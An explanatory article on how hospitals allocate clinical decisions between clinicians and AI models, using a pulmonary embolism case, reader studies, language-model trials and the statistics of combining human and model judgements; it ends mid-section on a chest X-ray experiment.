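# How hospitals divide clinical decisions between clinicians and AI models

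## What does a hospital decide when it adds a model to a clinical team?

Clinical decision support is software that helps health professionals prevent, diagnose or treat disease. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, applies the term to allergy warnings and reminders as well as to programs that interpret scans. Early systems, from the 1980s and 1990s, used "if-then" rules that drew on human expertise (Lawton, Porter and Habli, *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*, 2025). Most newer ones contain a machine-learning model, a program that developers train on large numbers of past cases.

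Model advice means any output of such a model that a clinician sees before deciding, whether a probability, a flag, a diagnosis or a suggested treatment. A hospital that buys a model needs rules for who sees the advice and when, who may act on it, and whether the clinician's judgement or the model's advice prevails when they conflict.

### One scan at two in the morning

A hypothetical 61-year-old woman comes to the emergency department at two in the morning, short of breath, nine days after a knee replacement. The emergency physician suspects a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. Without timely treatment, 20% to 30% of patients with a pulmonary embolism may die, according to *Evaluation of artificial intelligence for pulmonary embolism detection on CTPA*. The usual first imaging test is CT pulmonary angiography (CTPA), a CT scan of the lung arteries after an injection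 of contrast dye. A clot appears as a gap in the dye, which can be hard to see if the clot is in the small outer branches of the arteries, if vessels overlap, or if the patient breathes during the scan.

Two people and one model can read this scan. A resident, a doctor still training in radiology, is on duty in the hospital, and a senior radiologist is on call at home. The model runs on a remote server and receives scans automatically.

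Long before a patient arrives, the hospital decides which scans go to the model, and this is easy to get wrong. *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* (O'Herlihy, Gorman and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dublin hospital where a fault in the local routing initially kept some types of scan from reaching the clot-detection model. A resident who does not know about such a gap may assume that the model checked an unflagged scan and found no clot.

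When the model flags a scan, what staff see on the screen depends on the tool. In July 2024 the FDA cleared Aidoc's BriefCase-Triage to flag suspected clots on this kind of scan. Its users get a pop-up and a small, low-quality preview image, which is unmarked and captioned as not for diagnostic use. The hospital in Dublin uses a tool from the same company, but staff there see a saliency map, an overlay that highlights the area of concern. A resident who gets only a flag has to search the whole scan, while a highlighted area draws attention to one place and perhaps away from others.

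A hospital also decides who gets the alert. In Dublin it goes to a designated trainee. A hospital could send it to the senior radiologist too, or to the emergency physician, who might then begin treatment before any radiologist has looked. The hospital separately chooses when the advice appears. In work summarised in UCLA Health's *Researchers pose five guiding questions to improve the use of artificial intelligence*, a team lists three options: the advice appears at once, it appears after the physician's first review, or the physician switches it on and off.

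The resident studies the flagged scan and sees no clot. Reporting the scan as clear would be an override, a clinician's decision that goes against the model's advice. The hospital has to decide whether a resident may override alone at night or the senior radiologist must look first, and whether anyone records the disagreement. The Dublin trainees sort every flag into true positive, false positive or indeterminate, and they arrange a CT pulmonary angiogram for indeterminate findings. That rule works for routine scans on which a clot turns up by chance, but it doesn't help here because this patient has just had that test.

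For treatment, the hospital must decide who has decision authority, the right to settle what happens to a patient, including the right to act without another person's approval. Anticoagulants, the drugs that stop a clot from growing, also cause bleeding, and this patient has a fresh surgical wound. The hospital may let the emergency physician start them on the resident's word, or it may require the senior's. It must also decide who signs the report. In Dublin, a trainee and a board-certified radiologist both sign. But if the senior in our case signs at eight in the morning, six hours after the first injection, she can only correct the record and stop further doses.

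### Why the same model gives different results

The patient's outcome depends on the quality of the model's advice, the skill of the clinician who receives it, and the hospital's policy on who sees the advice, who acts on it and who decides. A hospital cannot judge any of these in isolation, as a simple calculation shows.

Suppose the hospital tests its model on 100 scans, 20 with a clot and 80 without. The model flags 18 of the 20 scans with clots, so its sensitivity, the share of people with the condition whom it flags, is 90%. The two clots it misses are false negatives. It also flags 8 of the 80 clear scans, which are false positives. It leaves the other 72 unflagged, so its specificity, the share of people without the condition whom it doesn't flag, is also 90%.

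Of the 26 flags, 18 (69%) are right. The model also needs to be well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the screen shows "70% likely" beside each of the 26 flags, the model is well calibrated on them. If it shows "95% likely", the number will mislead the resident, even though the model's sensitivity and specificity are unchanged.

The 69% also depends on how common clots are among the patients scanned. If the same model read 2,000 routine scans, of which only 20 contained a clot, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 18 true flags and 198 false ones, so about one flag in twelve would be right. Waking the senior radiologist for every flag might be tolerable for emergency patients with suspected clots, but it would be unreasonable for routine scans.

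Suppose that the resident, working alone on the original 100 scans, finds 15 of the 20 clots and reports no false ones. Suppose also that the model flags four of the five clots he misses. If he accepted those four flags, rejected the model's eight false ones and kept all his own correct findings, he would find 19 clots. The assisted clinician, the person who sees the model's advice, would then find more clots than the clinician alone (15) or the model alone (18). *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) calls this complementarity, which it defines as a team of human and AI achieving better outcomes than either achieves alone.

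A resident may give the model's advice too little weight or too much. If he dismisses every flag that contradicts his own reading, he still finds only 15 clots, because he rejects correct advice. This is called automation neglect. If he copies the model, he finds 18 clots, but he also reports eight that do not exist and misses one that he would have found unaided. This is called automation bias, and it leads clinicians to repeat the model's errors. The FDA distinguishes two kinds of resulting error: errors of commission, in which the clinician follows wrong advice (the eight false clots), and errors of omission, in which the clinician fails to act because no prompt came (the missed clot). According to the FDA, both are more likely in urgent situations, because the user has too little time to weigh other information.

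The same flags are less useful to the senior radiologist. She finds 19 of the 20 clots alone, so she can gain one at most, and she has the same eight false alarms to sort through. An accurate model can help a junior clinician (one in training or early practice) a lot but add very little for a senior clinician, who can decide unsupervised and checks the work of others.

The result changes again if the hospital has the resident read each scan first, without seeing the model's flag, and sends every disagreement to the senior. The resident and the model disagree on 13 scans: the four clots that only the model flags, the one that only the resident finds, and the eight false positives. If the senior reads all 13 correctly, the hospital finds 19 clots and treats nobody by mistake. She never sees the clot that both missed, because only disagreements go to her.

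The hospital might lower the model's threshold, the score above which it flags a scan. The model would then catch all 20 clots but flag 24 clear scans instead of eight. Under the same rule, the senior would review 29 scans instead of 13 to catch one more clot. Or the hospital might show the resident the flag before he reads the scan. If he then accepts a false flag, he and the model agree, so the senior doesn't review the scan, even though these are the scans that most need review.

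These figures also change over time. A resident who has read scans with a model's help for a year may find fewer than 15 clots on a night when the system is down. This loss of unaided ability is called deskilling.

### The main arrangements

According to Lawton and colleagues, in the most common form of AI decision support, the software recommends a course of action based on the patient's electronic data. The clinician then talks with the patient and decides whether to follow it. They stress that hospitals need not treat this arrangement as the default. The table lists the main alternatives.

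| Arrangement | Who sees what | Who acts | Who can stop the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | The clinician sees the case and opens the model's advice only if they want it | The clinician | The clinician, or a supervisor who checks the work |
| Advice alongside the case | The clinician sees the case and the advice together | The clinician | The clinician, by override, or a supervisor |
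| Model first | The model reads first; the clinician receives the case with its opinion attached | The clinician, who confirms, rejects or adds to that opinion | The clinician, as second reader |
| Clinician first | The clinician records an opinion, and only then does the advice appear to that clinician or to a third person | The clinician, or an arbiter if the two opinions differ | The clinician or the arbiter |
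| Triage | The model processes every case; chosen staff see a flag or a reordered list | The clinician who reads the case | The reading clinician can dismiss a flag, but usually nobody approves the new order |
| Deferral | The model processes every case; the clinician sees only those it passes on | The model on its share of cases, the clinician on the rest | For the model's share, nobody case by case; the hospital can change or suspend the rule |
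| Model decision, later human review | The model sees the case first; the clinician sees its decision afterwards | The model | The clinician, by veto, though perhaps after the decision has taken effect |

Real systems mix these. BriefCase-Triage does triage in the narrow sense. FDA's *Product Classification* limits this type of software to flagging urgent images for specified groups of users, without giving them any other information from its analysis. The product runs alongside the ordinary reading. It does not remove cases from the queue or move them down, and clinicians who get an alert must still view the full images. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* places such tools at the stage where a department decides which scans to read first, with the aim of getting to urgent findings sooner. But when only one resident is on duty, reading a flagged scan first makes another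 scan wait, even though the software does not move it down the list.

Triage can also determine how many people read a case. This matters most in breast screening, where many programmes use double reading. Two clinicians interpret the same image, and a rule settles any disagreement, often by adding a third reader. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of thirteen publications, groups the ways of adding a model into three types: the model can serve as an independent second reader, determine how many people read the image, or only annotate it.

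Small changes in the rule for when a model's reading counts shift considerable authority between clinicians and the model. In one design in *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, the model counts as the second reader whenever it agrees with the first human reader, and a second human reads the case only if they disagree. In a narrower variant, the model replaces the second human only when it and the first reader both classify the woman as not needing recall for further tests. In both designs at least one person reads every image, so the hospital delegates a reading to the model but never a patient's whole assessment.

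*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a more cautious approach, used in the GEMINI study. Two humans read each mammogram and a third settled disagreements, all without seeing the model's output. If they decided against recall but the model's output favoured it, two or three senior readers looked again with the suspicious regions marked. The model could prompt this extra review but could neither recall a woman nor clear her. The centre counted readers as experienced after three years of reading but required at least five years for this panel, an example of how the threshold for seniority depends on the purpose.

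*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes the reverse order. The model read first in some cases and a radiologist did in others, and a human second reader could then validate, dismiss or add marks. For a random share of cases, the researchers hid whether the first reader was human. A hospital can therefore also decide what to tell clinicians about the source of an opinion.

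The model has the most authority when it makes the decision and a clinician reviews it later. Lawton and colleagues tested a version in which the software deals directly with patients outside the consultation and a clinician afterwards approves or vetoes its decisions. For the woman with the suspected clot, the software would order the anticoagulant at 2.20 and a radiologist would review the order later. A veto would be worth much less in her case than in a decision about next month's tablets, because she might already have received the drug.

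### Four kinds of result

A hospital can check whether its arrangement works by measuring four things: the model's accuracy, the quality of clinicians' decisions, patients' outcomes and the burden on staff. A single night can go well on one measure and badly on another. For example, the model may correctly flag a clot and reviewers may approve of everything the resident did, but the patient may still bleed from the treatment and the senior radiologist may lose an hour's sleep.

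Accuracy on test cases is the easiest to measure. Researchers compare the model's readings with a reference standard, the answer they accept as true, so the measured accuracy depends on which standard they choose. To get clearance for BriefCase-Triage, Aidoc compared the software with the judgement of three senior radiologists on 499 scans. O'Herlihy and colleagues took the signed hospital report as the truth, so a clot that both the model and the radiologists missed would count as no clot. Even with a perfect standard, accuracy measures only how well the model does its task, which may be a small part of the clinician's. Sivaraman and colleagues point out that correct advice is unnecessary if it appears after the doctor has entered the order, and that a wrong diagnosis can still prompt a test that helps the patient.

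Expert ratings of care quality cover reasoning and communication, which an accuracy score leaves out. Clinicians who were not involved review what a colleague did or wrote and judge whether it was sound. Lawton and colleagues staged consultations between real clinicians and actors, then had other clinicians read the transcripts and judge whether the decisions were appropriate. These ratings depend on the reviewers' own standards, and a high rating does not show that any patient fared better.

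The hospital ultimately cares about patient outcomes, which for a lung clot are death, a further clot or a serious bleed. These take longer to observe and require many more patients, because most patients do well under either arrangement. Counting diagnoses is not a substitute for measuring outcomes, because some of the incidental clots that software helps to find are small and lie far out in the lung. O’Herlihy and colleagues note that clinical trials have not yet settled whether such clots need treatment.

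Time and workload cover the minutes until an alert, the hours until treatment, and the number of scans each radiologist must read. One of these can also improve without the others. An alert at 2.05 doesn't get the patient treated sooner if hospital policy makes treatment wait for a signature at eight. *Artificial intelligence to improve the detection and risk stratification*, the protocol for a study of AI in the diagnosis of lung clots, separates diagnostic accuracy, feasibility, and clinical and cost impact for this kind of reason. The study will compare the twelve months before a hospital introduces the software with the twelve months after.

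## Does a clinician with a model do better than either alone?

To learn whether a clinician's reading adds anything to a model's, a hospital has to compare the assisted clinician with the model alone as well as with the clinician alone. In the example of the 100 clot scans, the resident would find 18 clots instead of 15 if he copied the model, but the model finds those 18 without him. A hospital that compared only his assisted and unaided results would call the purchase a success without learning that his reading added nothing.

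Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, write the two comparisons as average gains. For any case, let T be the result when the clinician and the model handle it together, H the result for the clinician alone, and A the result for the model alone. Then:

- gain over the clinician = average of (T − H)
- gain over the model = average of (T − A)

Under their rule, an organisation keeps the joint arrangement only if each gain exceeds the minimum it has set for that comparison. If both minimums are zero, the rule is a test for complementarity. If we count only clots found, the resident who copies the model fails, because he gains 3 over working alone but 0 over the model alone. The resident who accepts the model's four correct flags and keeps his own findings passes, because he gains 4 over working alone and 1 over the model alone.

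Many studies report only how much a model improves clinicians' performance, partly on principle. According to *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, the comparison that matters for clinical practice is between physicians with AI and physicians without it, because regulators require human oversight and the software is meant to support decisions. That is reasonable where the law rules out using the model alone. Even there, comparing clinicians who use the model with the model alone shows a hospital how much good advice its clinicians discard.

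A hospital that runs the joint arrangement also faces a practical obstacle, because it observes only T. To measure H, a clinician has to read the case again without the model, which takes paid time. A is easy to obtain if the software stores the model's output, but someone must still score that output on the same scale as the clinicians' answers. Scoring is easy when the output is a probability but much harder when it is a treatment plan.

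This habit affects how to read the wider literature. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published between 2015 and 2025, found that most of them reported benefits for teams of clinicians and AI. The studies defined effectiveness inconsistently, and most used short-term measures of task performance. A reported benefit may therefore mean only that the first gain was positive.

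### Six settings scored against both alternatives

Khosravi and Huo calculated how much better clinicians with a model did than either alone, using two published reader studies, experiments in which clinicians judge the same cases with and without a model. Radiologists read chest X-rays in one study, and clinicians judged whether skin lesions were melanoma, a skin cancer, in the other. Both datasets include the model's predictions, so each case has results for the clinician alone, the model alone, and the two together.

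They scored every answer with a Brier reward, 1 − (p − y)², where p is the stated probability that the condition is present, and y is 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. When the condition is present, a reader who says 80% gets 0.96, and one who says 85% gets 0.9775. A reader who says 80% when it is absent gets 0.36.

The table gives the average gains, with standard errors in brackets. A standard error indicates how much an estimate would vary if researchers repeated the study. A "read" is one clinician's judgement of one case. Designs 2 and 3 are two versions of the X-ray experiment.

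| Setting | Reads | Gain over clinician alone | Gain over model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, design 2, no patient history | 1,980 | +0.0056 (0.0026) | −0.0175 (0.0055) |
| Chest X-ray, design 2, with patient history | 1,977 | +0.0024 (0.0031) | −0.0143 (0.0063) |
| Chest X-ray, design 3, no patient history | 875 | +0.0185 (0.0073) | −0.0246 (0.0091) |
| Chest X-ray, design 3, with patient history | 875 | +0.0106 (0.0076) | −0.0157 (0.0073) |
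| Melanoma, model advice | 1,508 | +0.0836 (0.0107) | −0.0206 (0.0108) |
| Melanoma, advice with explanations | 1,508 | +0.0713 (0.0107) | −0.0328 (0.0108) |

In all six settings, the assisted clinicians scored higher than the clinicians alone and lower than the model alone. Some of these differences could be due to chance. Khosravi and Huo count a gain as established only if its lower bound, the estimate minus 1.645 standard errors, is above zero. In the first row, the gain over the clinician has a lower bound of 0.0056 − 0.0043 = 0.0013, so it passes. Four of the six gains over the clinician pass, and the two that fail come from the X-ray settings in which readers also had the patient's history.

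None of the gains over the model passes, and the upper bounds in all six rows are below zero, which shows that assisted clinicians did worse than the model. In the first row, the upper bound is −0.0175 + 0.0090 = −0.0085. Failing the test would not be enough to show this, because a small study with a gain of −0.005 and a standard error of 0.02 would also fail, although its assisted clinicians might really be better than the model.

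The result for the melanoma setting without explanations is the least certain. Its upper bound is −0.0028, but this rises just above zero with the stricter, more common two-sided 95% interval. The workflow therefore did worse than the model by either standard in five of the six settings, but only by the more lenient standard in this one. Khosravi and Huo describe the margins as far larger than their standard errors, which overstates margins of 1.9 to 3.2 standard errors.

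The differences on the X-rays are also small. A shortfall of 0.0175 is equivalent to saying 80% instead of 85% for a finding that is present, and many such differences would not change treatment. The Brier reward also favours well-calibrated probabilities. Developers can adjust a model's percentages against thousands of past cases, but most radiologists describe findings in words. A radiologist might therefore make the same decision as the model and still score lower. Some clinicians judged the same case more than once, and their first look may have influenced the second.

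A model can also be useful for speed, not only accuracy. In the X-ray data, an assisted read took 117 seconds and an unaided read took 176. A hospital short of radiologists might keep the model just to save that time, provided that accuracy did not fall.

These experiments used selected cases, so a hospital may want to measure the two gains on its own patients, which it can do without having every case read again. Khosravi and Huo propose predicting each missing result from what the hospital already knows about the case, then having a random sample reread to get the true results and correct the predictions. If a case had a one-in-five chance of being reread, its correction counts five times, to represent similar cases that weren't. Poor predictions make the estimated average less precise but don't bias it.

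The number of cases needed depends on how variable the results are and how close the gain is to the minimum. If the gap between the gain and the minimum halves, the hospital needs four times as many cases. The method therefore assigns more of the available cases to whichever comparison is harder to settle. It was tested in simulations of a workflow that beat both alternatives, against a standard method that ignores how close each gain is to its minimum. When one comparison was much harder than the other, the method detected that the workflow was better than both alternatives 77.1% of the time, compared with 65.1% for the standard method. When the two comparisons were similarly hard, it did worse than the standard method (39.1% against 44.4%).

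### Trials with language models

The models in those reader studies make one narrow judgement, but a large language model, a program that is trained on text and answers in prose, can suggest diagnoses and whole treatment plans. Goh and colleagues (2024) ran an early randomised trial of such a model with 50 physicians, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Half diagnosed written cases with their usual reference sources and GPT-4, then a leading model from OpenAI, while the others used only their usual sources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 26 were attending physicians, who practise unsupervised, and 24 were residents, and each had an hour for up to six cases.

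Raters scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial rules out a large average benefit from access but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. After adjustment, it scored 16 points higher than physicians without access, with a wide confidence interval of 2 to 30.

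The physicians were randomly assigned to have GPT-4 or not, so the first comparison fairly tests the effect of access to it. The model-only result was an exploratory addition. It suggests that physicians with GPT-4 failed to use much of the information it could have provided, but the trial did not test why. This result prompted a follow-up trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, which used a GPT-4 assistant built for collaboration and tested whether the model or the clinician should assess a case first.

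Goh and colleagues then turned from diagnosis to treatment and other next steps. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a 2025 journal article, they randomly assigned 92 physicians to work through five cases with or without GPT-4. This time, access raised scores by 6.5 percentage points (interval 2.7 to 10.2) and added about 119 seconds per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. The assisted physicians scored about as well as GPT-4 alone.

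In that trial, physicians with the model did better than physicians without it, but not clearly better than the model alone. The two trials differed in their tasks, scoring and the information physicians received, so they do not establish that language models help more with treatment than with diagnosis.

Both trials used a model that is now several generations old. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger test, and a revised version of the paper includes a randomised study run in April 2026 with GPT-5.4. The researchers drew 100 cases from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice about a patient. The participants were 101 attending physicians, mostly in internal, family and emergency medicine.

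In this crossover study, every physician worked on two cases under each of three conditions, in an order that varied between physicians. In the first condition, they could search the internet and consult medical references but not use AI. In the second, they had a chat window with GPT-5.4. In the third, they could use anything they liked, including commercial AI products for clinicians. They wrote an assessment and a plan for each case.

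Wu and colleagues scored the plans by the harm they might do. At least three physicians, including two or more specialists, had rated a long list of possible actions for each case on a scale from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more meant that a good plan should include the action, and a rating of 3 or less meant that it should not. Leaving out a needed action and recommending a harmful one both counted as errors. Mild, moderate and severe errors had weights of 1, 8 and 24.

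Recall is the share of the total weight of needed actions that a plan covers, where an action has more weight if leaving it out could cause more harm. Suppose a case has seven needed actions. Leaving out one could cause severe harm, leaving out either of two others could cause moderate harm, and leaving out any of the remaining four could cause mild harm. The weights add up to 44, of which the most important action accounts for 24. A plan that includes only that action has a recall of 55%, while a plan that includes the other six has a recall of 45%.

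Precision is the weighted share of a plan's recommendations that are appropriate. If the one-action plan also recommends something moderately harmful, its precision is 24 out of 32, or 75%. The final score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. This plan's F1 is about 63%.

Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than in the one that did not. These are the two randomised comparisons, and they measure the effect of offering AI, whether or not physicians used it. Of the 101 physicians, 72 sent at least one message to the GPT-5.4 assistant. When they used it, they exchanged an average of 1.8 messages per case.

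The gap was larger when Wu and colleagues regrouped the answers by whether the physician had actually used AI. This comparison was not randomised, because physicians chose whether to open the assistant. More careful physicians may have used it more, or physicians may have skipped it on cases they found easy. Wu and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and non-causal. A hospital that buys such a tool should expect an effect closer to the smaller, randomised one unless it can also change how often staff use the tool.

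The comparison with the model alone was not randomised either. Leading models answered the same 100 cases, and the same automated grader scored their answers. Physicians who used AI scored below many of the models. They had left out many appropriate recommendations that the assistant had given them. If they had added all of its recommendations to their plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' actual plans and the assistant's responses to them.

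That combined score shows that physicians and the model made different errors, but nobody in the study worked that way. A clinic that followed every suggestion would also order more tests and book more follow-up visits, which cost money and take time. The raters considered only medical harm to the patient.

The scoring may also exaggerate the gap between physicians and models. The grader was strict and often counted an action as missing if a plan only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a busy doctor may do without writing down. The researchers also built the scoring lists from actions proposed by eight language models, so a physician's sound but unusual idea might not be on them. However, physicians and models received nearly identical instructions, and the grader agreed with physician reviewers about as well as the reviewers agreed with each other.

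### Results across many studies

Outside medicine too, people working with AI usually outperform people alone, but not the better of people alone or AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), they found that combinations of people and AI scored 0.64 above people alone but 0.23 below the better of people alone or AI alone. These figures are in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples.

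The result depended on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. When the people did, the combination scored 0.46 above the people alone, and when the AI did, the combination scored 0.54 below the AI alone. If the pattern holds in hospitals, a model that improves a specialist's readings may have a different effect with a resident, who does better with the model than without it but worse than the model alone. A team can also start to do worse than the model alone simply because the hospital installs a better model.

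The pooled result should be treated with caution, because most of these experiments were not about medicine and the search for studies ended before most trials of language models with doctors. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed all 74 studies and argues that the pooled result is too pessimistic, because the experiments paid too little attention to human learning. A radiologist who works with one model for months may learn where it tends to fail, which a volunteer in a single session has little chance to do.

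Reviews confined to health care reach similar conclusions. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare: 1 + 1 > 2?* (Liu, Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) combined 52 studies. According to Qian's summary in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2026), AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on language models preliminary and highly uncertain. According to *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), Wang and colleagues found that clinicians working with a model did not reliably outperform the better of the two alone. They recommend trials during routine work at several hospitals, with safety and errors as priority outcomes.

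A clinician and a model can do better together than either alone only if they make different mistakes. In the clot example, the model missed two clots and the resident caught one of them, so together they could find 19. If he had missed both, they could have found only the 18 that the model finds alone, and he could have helped only by rejecting its false alarms.

Some evidence suggests that clinicians and models make different mistakes. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a comparison by Zöller and colleagues (2025) in which physicians and language models answered the same 2,133 written cases. Physicians' errors differed from models' errors more than different models' errors differed from each other. A clinician may therefore catch mistakes that a second model would share with the first. But *Complementary Vulnerabilities* limits any claim that clinicians and models complement each other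 to a particular task, mix of patients, model version and way of working, so a hospital has to check it again when any of these changes.

### If the model scores higher, should the clinician go?

If the model alone beats the assisted clinician, that suggests letting the model work alone. In April 2026, Brodeur, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues published striking evidence on models alone in *Science*. Medical Brief's *AI beats doctors in Harvard emergency triage diagnosis trial* describes their experiment with the records of 76 patients at a Boston emergency room. OpenAI's o1 model and two doctors read the same information from each patient's arrival, typically vital signs, basic personal details and a few sentences from a nurse. The model gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of cases, and the doctors did so in 50% to 55%.

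With more detail, the model reached 82% and the doctors 70% to 79%, a difference that could be due to chance. In another experiment, on treatment plans for five written cases, the model scored 89%, compared with 34% for 46 doctors using conventional resources. In one of the emergency cases, a patient with a blood clot in the lungs was getting worse, and the doctors thought the anticoagulants were failing. The patient had a history of lupus, an immune disease, and the model correctly suggested that it might be causing inflammation in the lungs.

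These results support using the model for a second opinion, but they do not show that it could do the doctors' job, because other people had already done much of that job before the model began. A nurse had spoken to the patient, measured the vital signs and decided what to write down. In the electronic consultations studied by Wu and colleagues, a primary care doctor had already seen the patient and framed a question, and the researchers added details where a case lacked information. A hospital that removes the clinician has to find another way to collect these facts, and the model may score lower if they are incomplete or wrong.

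The model may also lack information that someone at the bedside has. The Boston experiment used only text, so it did not test whether the model could judge how distressed or ill a patient looked. For the woman with the suspected clot after her knee replacement, the emergency physician can see whether the wound is oozing before starting an anticoagulant. If nobody has recorded this, the model cannot take it into account. In both designs of the chest X-ray research, the assisted radiologists came closer to the model when they had the patient's history. This suggests that extra information may help, although the differences are too small to rule out chance.

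The reference answers can also be wrong. Suppose a radiologist gives a 90% probability to a real clot, the model gives it 10%, and the reference standard wrongly lists the scan as clear. The radiologist then gets a Brier reward of 0.19 and the model gets 0.99. If this happens on 2 scans in 100 and they do equally well on the rest, the radiologist's average reward is 0.016 lower, close to the shortfall in the first row of the table, although she was the better reader. Errors in the other direction would favour her, so a hospital needs to check the cases where the radiologist and the model disagree before it trusts a small difference.

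An average score also doesn't show how severe the worst mistakes are. Across the models that Wu and colleagues tested, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases had plans that could potentially cause severe harm, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A clinician with a lower average score than the model could still be useful as a reviewer if she caught most of these errors. That would need to be measured, since she might miss the same omissions or remove correct advice. The reviewer could also be a second model. Wu and colleagues found that review by a different model worked better than having a model check its own work, but the gains depended on a strong model making the final decision.

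Keeping the clinician also has drawbacks. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of these cases, a higher share than with any model's plan. When a patient would otherwise wait months for a specialist, a model's imperfect advice may be better than the available care, and requiring a specialist to approve every answer could prolong the wait.

A higher score for the model is therefore a reason to test it alone on a defined task, measuring patients' outcomes and making someone responsible for the information it receives. The case for such a test is stronger for reading routine X-rays, where the image contains most of what a radiologist would use, than for deciding whether to give an anticoagulant to a patient with a fresh wound. Even if the model reads X-rays better on average, it may do worse on an identifiable group of scans, which could go to a radiologist.

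## Why does accurate advice often fail to improve decisions?

A clinician who receives a model's advice usually has an opinion already and must combine the two into one decision. How far she should change her opinion depends on how strong the advice is and how much of it she already knew. Clinicians misjudge both, so even a model that outperforms most of them may not improve their decisions on average.

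### How to combine a reading with a model's advice

The correct method works with odds, the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. Prior odds are the odds before the clinician considers new evidence, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards. A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence: how many times more often it turns up in patients with the condition than in patients without it. If the pieces of evidence are independent, then:

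posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the clinician's reading × likelihood ratio of the model's advice

The hypothetical clot model flagged 90% of scans with clots and 10% of clear ones, so its flag has a likelihood ratio of 9.

Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of a clot before the scan. The resident sees a faint gap in the dye that is three times as common in patients with a clot as in those without, which gives his reading a likelihood ratio of 3. The model also flags the scan, and its flag has a likelihood ratio of 9. The posterior odds are 1/9 × 3 × 9, or 3 to 1, so the correct probability of a clot is 75%.

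Suppose the resident gives the model only half weight, which is called automation neglect. Researchers usually measure weight on the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so half weight means he multiplies the odds by the square root of 9, which is 3. His odds are then 1/9 × 3 × 3 = 1, or a probability of 50%.

He can also go wrong by using the formula when the evidence is not independent. His reading and the model's flag are independent if, among patients with a clot, his reading gives no clue to whether the model will flag the scan, and the same is true among patients without one. They are not independent if both are based on the same faint gap. In the extreme case, his reading adds nothing to the flag, so the odds are 1/9 × 9 = 1 and the correct answer is 50%. If he multiplies by both ratios anyway, he counts the gap twice and gets 75%.

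These errors matter when they move his estimate across the treatment threshold, the probability above which treating is the better choice. Suppose the hospital sets the threshold at 60% for this patient because her fresh wound makes giving an unnecessary anticoagulant one and a half times as bad as leaving a clot untreated.

| Evidence | What the resident does | His estimate | Correct estimate | Action at a 60% threshold |
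|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Gives both full weight | 75% | 75% | Treats, correctly |
| Independent | Gives the model half weight | 50% | 75% | Withholds treatment, wrongly |
| Same feature | Multiplies by both ratios | 75% | 50% | Treats, wrongly |
| Same feature | Multiplies by both, but gives the model half weight | 50% | 50% | Withholds treatment, correctly |

In the last row two mistakes cancel. A hospital that looked only at his decision would conclude that he had used the advice well.

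The resident's reading alone puts the chance of a clot at 25%, and the model's flag alone puts it at 50%. The correct combined estimate is 75% if the evidence behind them is independent and 50% if it is shared, but the resident cannot tell from the numbers which is the case. The model's 50% also looks uninformative, although for a patient who started at 10% it means the odds have risen ninefold.

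Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove a general version of this problem in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. They consider clinicians or models with well-calibrated probabilities, and any fixed rule that turns those probabilities into a yes or no, such as averaging them or following whoever is more confident. Unless the rule practically always follows the same party, it will do worse than the least accurate party on some sets of cases. The one exception is that the rule can safely defer to a party who is completely certain, because a well-calibrated party is always right when certain.

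Peng and colleagues do not show that such bad cases are common. A hospital can avoid the problem by collecting data on how its clinicians' errors correlate with its model's. But a resident looking at a percentage during a shift doesn't have that data, and so could still run into the problem even after doing the arithmetic perfectly.

### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured how professionals handle this problem. The latest revision (August 2026) covers 227 radiologists, who judged chest X-rays from the records of 324 past patients at Stanford. For each possible finding, they estimated its probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the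 chest.

The researchers separately varied whether radiologists saw the model's probabilities and whether they saw the clinical history, which included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The radiologists always saw the X-ray. One group of 159 saw different patients in each of the four conditions. Another 33, from a hospital group in Vietnam, read X-rays from the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between repeat readings so that they would forget their earlier answers. The remaining 35 read X-rays from 50 patients without the model and then again with it.

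CheXpert, a model from 2019, uses only the chest X-ray image. Early tests of these models compared them with radiologists working separately. In one test, CheXpert classified five findings better than two of three radiologists. This suggested that it would make a good assistant, although no radiologist in these tests had to combine a model's assessment with their own.

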